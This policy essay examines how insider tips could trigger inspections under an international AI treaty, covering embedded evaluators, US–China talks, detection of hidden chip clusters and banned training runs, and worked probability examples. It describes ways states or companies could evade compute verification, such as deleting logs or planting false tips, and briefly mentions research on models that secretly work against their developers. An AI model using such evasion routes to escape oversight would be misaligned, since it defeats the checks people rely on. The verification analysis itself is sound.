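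An American who gave a tip directly to Chinese officials would face deep suspicion. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned abruptly before the Shenzhen summit over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The draft would forbid the United States to prosecute a whistleblower who made a protected report to Beijing. Congress seems very unlikely to pass such a law in this political climate, though Americans would expect China to give the same protection to a Chinese engineer who took a tip to a U.S. consulate.

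The company would also resist, and the government would probably need a criminal search warrant to get inspectors in, as it does for chemical challenge inspections. American laboratories are already nervous about outsiders they choose themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as recently as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having laboratory staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

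Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve whole reports. But if the companies negotiate this hard with American non-profit groups, they would fight much harder against inspectors sent by Beijing, as Pfizer resisted its Russian visitors.

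A laboratory might still welcome an inspection if a specific rumour was damaging its business and it had a good answer, as Evans Medical had for the Russians.

### Have the embedded evaluators arrived?

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Some had arrived by late November, on terms that differed between the companies.

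Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

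OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because assessors get the access each evaluation needs rather than the general access an employee has. That seems a fair reading of OpenAI's description, although the company presents the agreements as a first phase.

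The most important term for insider tips bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. So if an employee tells an evaluator about a dangerous training run, the evaluator must treat this as a lead and corroborate it from records. This is a sensible standard for publishing an accusation, but the evaluator needs enough access to find the records, and the company has agreed to the scope of that access in advance.

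Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, the dismissals have made tips less likely, whatever the company's reason for them.

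Embedded evaluators could be valuable to inspectors under an AI treaty, because they would know the buildings and the staff and could secure the right records in the first hour after a tip. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Beijing would also have little reason to trust American evaluators chosen by American companies. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would themselves supply auditors to high-risk organisations. This would solve the problem of trust, but it would put Chinese officials inside the companies that are now negotiating over METR.

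### What the US–China dialogue has produced

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the Chinese one calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

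Since then the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the two sides plan to use the dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models, and the channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Public reports do not make clear whether the dialogue held a formal session in November, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

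These plans cover talks and warnings but give neither side a right to inspect. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would include the MIRI draft.

The incident channel could still be useful for insider tips. If the United States learned of a dangerous training run in China, it could ask the Chinese government about the run privately, without a treaty or a vote, and leave out anything that might identify the source. China could do the same. A government could also use the channel to admit to an accident at one of its own companies before a rival heard about it from an employee.

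The germ weapons case shows the limits of this approach, since the private protest to Moscow brought a false denial and then months of delay. A company could finish a training run and copy the model in less time.

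## How much evidence should open a data centre or laboratory: a worked example

Evidence that justifies entering one building may be too weak for another, because buildings differ in what outsiders can check beforehand and in what their owners could remove with a day's notice. The MIRI draft would use the same phrase, "credible information", for every allegation, whether the tip is about a hidden cluster of AI chips, a training run above the limit at a declared data centre, or banned research in a small laboratory.

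### A hidden chip cluster

Suppose an electrician reports that a warehouse holds thousands of undeclared AI chips. Whether anyone can check this from outside depends mostly on how many chips there are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

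| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Rows of tall cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly, if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Rarely |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No |

Satellites can find the largest of these because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. Ten thousand chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings of that size have a cooling tower. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

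Electricity records could also support the electrician's account, since a data centre draws power steadily day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories, and a small cluster would not stand out among millions of commercial customers. A cheating government could also order the local utility not to share its records.

Sales records may be more useful. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If the warehouse's owner had bought 5,000 chips that were not at any declared site, that would support the tip better than a photograph of the roof.

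Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data centre is easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, because deliveries and staff attract no attention at such a building. It also concludes that the best time to detect an underwater site is during construction. The electrician could tell analysts when the equipment arrived, so that they knew which old satellite pictures to examine.

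A day's notice would not help the owner of a large cluster much. Moving thousands of chips takes lorries and many hours, and an emptied hall would still contain transformers, cooling pipes and heavy cabling. The owner could wipe the chips' memory, but inspectors would only need to find the chips, since the violation is failing to declare them. A hundred chips in a container could leave on one lorry, so a tip about a cluster that small is hard to check and soon out of date.

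### A training run above the limit at a declared site

Now suppose an engineer says that her company trained a forbidden model last month in a data centre that inspectors already know about. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a state's own intelligence can show the broad outline of another state's activity, such as its investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably show which computations are running. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes a similar problem with Epoch AI's mapping of American data centres, where even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much.

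Support for the engineer's report would therefore have to come from monitoring inside the building. In one method, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting, the company keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, partly by rerunning samples of the work. The company then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are too few for a violation.

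How accurate the register must be depends on the size of the site. The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is an assumption, a run at the limit takes

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

A site with 10,000 chips could finish that run in just under three days, using about 10 per cent of its monthly capacity, while a site with 100,000 chips could finish it in seven hours, using about 1 per cent. An audit that leaves 5 per cent of the month's capacity unexplained would detect the run at the smaller site but could miss it at the larger one. At the largest data centres, an insider who named the day and the racks would help inspectors more than a general improvement in the accounting.

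Other proposals would preserve evidence for inspectors to examine later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on the cables into and out of a data centre to compute fingerprints of all the data that passes. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the data behind a particular fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes evidence that would link each computation to the chip that performed it and the time it was performed.

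With such equipment, a day's delay would matter little, because the company could not change last month's fingerprints. Failure to produce the matching data would also be evidence. Without the equipment, the company could delete the model, or copy it elsewhere and erase the logs, long before inspectors arrived, and they would find the same chips as on their previous visit.

The equipment for checking what data centres compute is not ready. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on this, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three that rely on people. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

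### Banned research in a small laboratory

The third tip comes from a researcher who says that six colleagues are working on a forbidden way to train models more cheaply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher calls a cluster that small "effectively undetectable". The MIRI draft requires monitoring only above 16 H100s, so the cluster would also be legal, and the only violation would be how the laboratory used it.

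The traces outsiders might find are mostly financial or social, such as extra chip rentals, specialist hires or a revealing publication. A second member of the team might come forward. If the laboratory sells a model, evaluators could test whether it has improved more than the permitted methods can explain. Scher regards such a result only as a reason to investigate further, because researchers cannot yet predict well how a change in training will affect what a model can do.

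A day's notice is most damaging here, because someone can delete the code in minutes and carry a notebook out in a bag. But research usually leaves a paper trail, as Scher points out, and parts of it may be on machines that the team does not control, such as a cloud provider's billing system. The researchers also remember what they did. Inspectors who arrive a day late should plan to question people separately, compare their answers, and look for gaps in the records.

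Scher suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The judge would still need to know how strong a tip must be.

### How likely is a tip to be true?

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites, five of which are cheating. Each year insiders report 20 per cent of the cheating sites and, through malice or mistake, 1 per cent of the honest ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

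The inspectorate should expect one true tip a year, which is 20 per cent of five, and about ten false ones, which is 1 per cent of 995. The chance that any one tip is true is

1 ÷ (1 + 9.95) ≈ 9 per cent

Although an insider is 20 times likelier to report a cheating site than an honest one, ten of the eleven tips are wrong.

Analysts can then look for an anomaly from outside, such as cooling equipment that doesn't fit the building. Suppose that 60 per cent of cheating sites and 6 per cent of honest sites show one. Among the sites that insiders report, we would expect 0.6 cheating sites and about 0.6 honest ones to have an anomaly, so finding one raises the chance that the tip is true to 50 per cent. If analysts find none, the chance falls to 4 per cent.

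The result is very sensitive to false tips. The table compares the first case with one in which insiders report 10 per cent of honest sites.

| | Tips about 1% of honest sites | Tips about 10% of honest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Tips a year | About 11 | About 100 |
| Chance that a tip alone is true | 9% | 1% |
| With an outside anomaly | 50% | 9% |
| After a search that finds no anomaly | 4% | 0.4% |

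A tenfold rise in false tips exactly cancels the evidence gained from the anomaly. An inspectorate could therefore gain as much by discouraging careless reports as by buying better satellites.

An anomaly without a tip would be weaker evidence than a tip without an anomaly. About 63 of the 1,000 sites would have an anomaly but no tip, and only three of those, about 5 per cent, would be cheating. On these numbers, a rule like the test ban treaty's, which accepts instrument readings but apparently not insider tips, would exclude the stronger evidence. With the higher rate of false tips, an anomaly alone would be stronger evidence than a tip alone.

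### When an inspection is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the site is cheating, d the chance that an inspection of a cheating site finds enough to expose it, H the harm that exposure would avert, and C the cost of inspecting. The cost includes the quarrel between governments, the secrets inspectors might see, and the danger to the source. An inspection is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost, or p × d × H > C. Rearranged, the rule is to inspect when

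p > C ÷ (d × H)

If the harm averted is 20 times the cost of an inspection, and the inspection has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, the probability of cheating must reach 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 10 per cent, to justify inspecting. With few false tips, an uncorroborated report gives a probability of 9 per cent, just short of the threshold, while a corroborated one gives 50 per cent and easily passes. With many false tips, even the corroborated report falls just short.

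A threshold of ten per cent is far below the proof that accused governments usually demand. It is low because the burden of an inspection is small compared with the harm it could prevent. Nine in ten inspections made at the threshold would be of innocent sites. The drafters of a treaty with this rule would have to tell members to expect that and avoid treating a fruitless inspection as an abuse.

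The threshold also depends on how quickly inspectors get in. If a delay reduces d from 50 to 10 per cent, the threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The owner of a small laboratory can destroy evidence fastest, so a tip about one may need the most corroboration, even though it is the hardest to corroborate. Getting inspectors in faster would help more than loosening the definition of "credible".

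H should include only the harm that governments would prevent. After North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the Security Council did little. If governments had only a 50 per cent chance of acting on a finding, H would halve and the threshold would double to 20 per cent.

The rule leaves out deterrence, which is a reason to inspect somewhat more often than it suggests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, borrows a condition from cryptography: cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the gain. If inspectors follow up only corroborated tips, a cheating site's yearly chance of exposure is

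0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6 per cent

so being caught must cost about 17 times what cheating would gain. If they follow up every tip, the chance is 10 per cent and the penalty need be only ten times the gain. In a comment on a related post, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reader objected that this reasoning works only if an alarm really means cheating. That is a good reason to attach penalties to what inspectors find or to a refusal to admit them, and never to the alarm itself, since half of even the corroborated tips in the example are false.

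### Cheaper steps first

The inspectorate can also respond to a tip with something less than a full inspection. Steps with a smaller cost, C, should have lower thresholds, even though they are less likely to expose a cheat. The table gives invented values for four steps, setting the cost of a full inspection at 1 and the harm averted at 20.

| Step | Cost | Chance of exposing a cheat | Beats doing nothing if p exceeds | Beats the step above if p exceeds |
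|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck pictures, registers and fingerprints already held | 0.01 | 10% | 0.5% | – |
| Ask the inspected state for records | 0.1 | 20% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Visit named racks or rooms and interview staff | 0.4 | 40% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Full short-notice inspection | 1 | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The last column is more useful because it compares each step with the next cheapest. Choosing a full inspection over a narrow visit adds 0.6 to the cost and 10 percentage points to the chance of exposure, so the threshold is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 20), or 30 per cent. An uncorroborated tip at 9 per cent therefore justifies a narrow visit, and a corroborated one at 50 per cent justifies a full inspection.

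The steps also make it manageable to handle many false tips. Rechecking the records for all 100 tips would cost as much as one full inspection and find anomalies for about seven, each with a 9 per cent chance of being true. Seven narrow visits would then cost about as much as three full inspections. The MIRI draft limits each country to 20 full inspections a year, so inspecting all 100 sites in full would be impossible if they were in one country.

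The order must change when asking would warn a cheat. If a request for records let the owner hide enough to halve the chance of exposure, a full inspection afterwards would need a p of at least 20 per cent. So the inspectorate should do whatever it can do silently and then choose between asking and going, according to the kind of site:

- **Hidden cluster.** Analysts should check old satellite pictures and chip sales first, which takes days and warns nobody. For a large cluster this delay costs little. If the pictures or the sales records support the tip, inspectors should go straight in, because the owner's explanation would be worth little.
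- **Declared site.** If fingerprints exist, the inspectorate can safely ask for the matching data, since the company cannot change the fingerprints. A visit to the named racks would follow if the data were missing or did not match. Without fingerprints, asking first would mainly give the company time.
- **Small laboratory.** There is little to recheck, and a question would probably destroy the evidence. A narrow visit with interviews should come first, and quickly. If the team's accounts conflict, the inspectors could ask for a wider search.

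Each step can raise or lower p for the next one. If a narrow visit finds that someone has removed the racks an engineer had reported, the chance of cheating may rise past 30 per cent at once. Inspectors would therefore need authority to widen a visit without another council vote, because waiting for one would give the accused extra days when the evidence was strongest.

### Where the example could mislead

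Nobody knows how many sites would cheat, so a government could choose numbers that gave the answer it wanted. Even careful estimates vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimated how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the group, quotes the range as 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. The post says the group's members disagreed and remain very uncertain.

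Some conclusions depend on how many sites cheat. If one site in 1,000 cheats, an uncorroborated tip is about 2 per cent likely to be true and a corroborated one about 17 per cent. If 50 in 1,000 cheat, the figures are about 51 and 91 per cent. The right response to an uncorroborated tip therefore ranges from rechecking records to a full inspection. In every case, though, corroboration makes a tip much more likely to be true, and steps that take little effort, such as rechecking records, are sensible.

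The estimate of harm is even more open to dispute. People who think that superintelligence could kill everyone might put H at 1,000 times the cost of an inspection, or far more. At 1,000 times, the threshold for a full inspection falls to 0.2 per cent, and the inspectorate would visit all 100 sites in the bad year to find perhaps one cheat every two years. But governments would become less tolerant as fruitless visits added up. The cost of each inspection would rise, and some members might leave the treaty, a harm the formula omits.

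Two rival governments do not have to agree on any of these values. They could negotiate a short list of the evidence that justifies each step. For example, a tip from one named insider with first-hand knowledge could justify a narrow visit, and independent records that support the insider could justify a full inspection. The arithmetic would help them see which items were too strict or too loose. After some years, the inspectorate would have real figures for how many tips had proved true.

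The calculation also assumes that the tip and the anomaly are independent. Suppose a worker sees new generators behind a warehouse and guesses that it hides a data centre. Analysts then find the generators in a satellite image and count them as corroboration, although the worker's guess was based on the same generators. If half of the false tips arise this way, the chance that a corroborated tip is true falls from 50 to about 10 per cent, which justifies a narrow visit but not a full inspection. Much of the support for Curveball's story had a similar weakness.

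Analysts can reduce the problem by asking how the insider knows, and by looking for evidence the insider could not have seen, such as the chip sales records, which an electrician would not normally have access to. Three of the six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) rely on people, and one person could be the source for all three. Agreement between a power meter and a whistleblower is more convincing than agreement among those three layers.

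A hostile government could also plant false tips, either to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory or to waste their time. It would choose innocent sites that already looked suspicious. If it planted ten such tips a year, the chance that a corroborated tip was true would fall from 50 to about 5 per cent. A cheating government might plant tips about its own innocent sites so that the inspectorate stopped taking tips seriously.

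The graded response limits what a planted tip can achieve. Rechecking records reveals nothing new to the government that planted the tip, and a narrow visit reveals only a few racks or rooms. A planted source with access to the site could still supply hidden details that make a tip convincing, so the inspectorate should also record which governments forwarded tips that failed and give less weight to later tips from them.

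Rewards need similar care. Scher suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for paying AI whistleblowers. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A false report earns nothing, since there is no penalty to share. An insider usually needs asylum, however, before anyone knows whether the report is true.

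Some research will leave no trace outside the laboratory. Analysts then learn nothing from finding no anomaly, and the chance that the tip is true stays at 9 per cent instead of falling to 4. A treaty that always required outside corroboration would keep inspectors out of small laboratories.

The alternative is to accept a second insider as corroboration. If the two are independent, and the second is also 20 times as likely to report a cheating site as an honest one, the chance of cheating rises from 9 to about 67 per cent. But two colleagues may be repeating the same rumour, so interviewers would have to establish what each of them saw.

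Inspecting a small laboratory may also avert less harm. According to Scher, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test its methods. Reviewers might catch the research at that point by looking for unfamiliar methods in the training they monitor at declared sites. If H is only five times the cost of a full inspection and d is 20 per cent, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, so a full inspection is never worth it. If interviews cost a tenth as much and have the same chance of success, their threshold is 10 per cent, which one tip nearly meets. But a good idea is easy to copy, and finding it later at a large data centre would not remove it from the laboratories that already had it.

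Intrusive searches of small groups of researchers are also easy to abuse. Scher warns that governments could use some of the methods in his paper for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could tell a foreign inspectorate that a dissident's university group was doing forbidden work, and use the resulting search to look through the group's messages. This risk is a strong argument for the judge he proposes, and for letting inspectors see only material relevant to the alleged research.

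Insiders may become scarcer. Scher expects that AI systems may do most AI research within several years, and a secret project would then need chips but few people. If insiders reported only 5 per cent of cheating sites instead of 20, a lone tip would have about a 2 per cent chance of being true, and three in four of the cheating sites that insiders now expose would go unreported.
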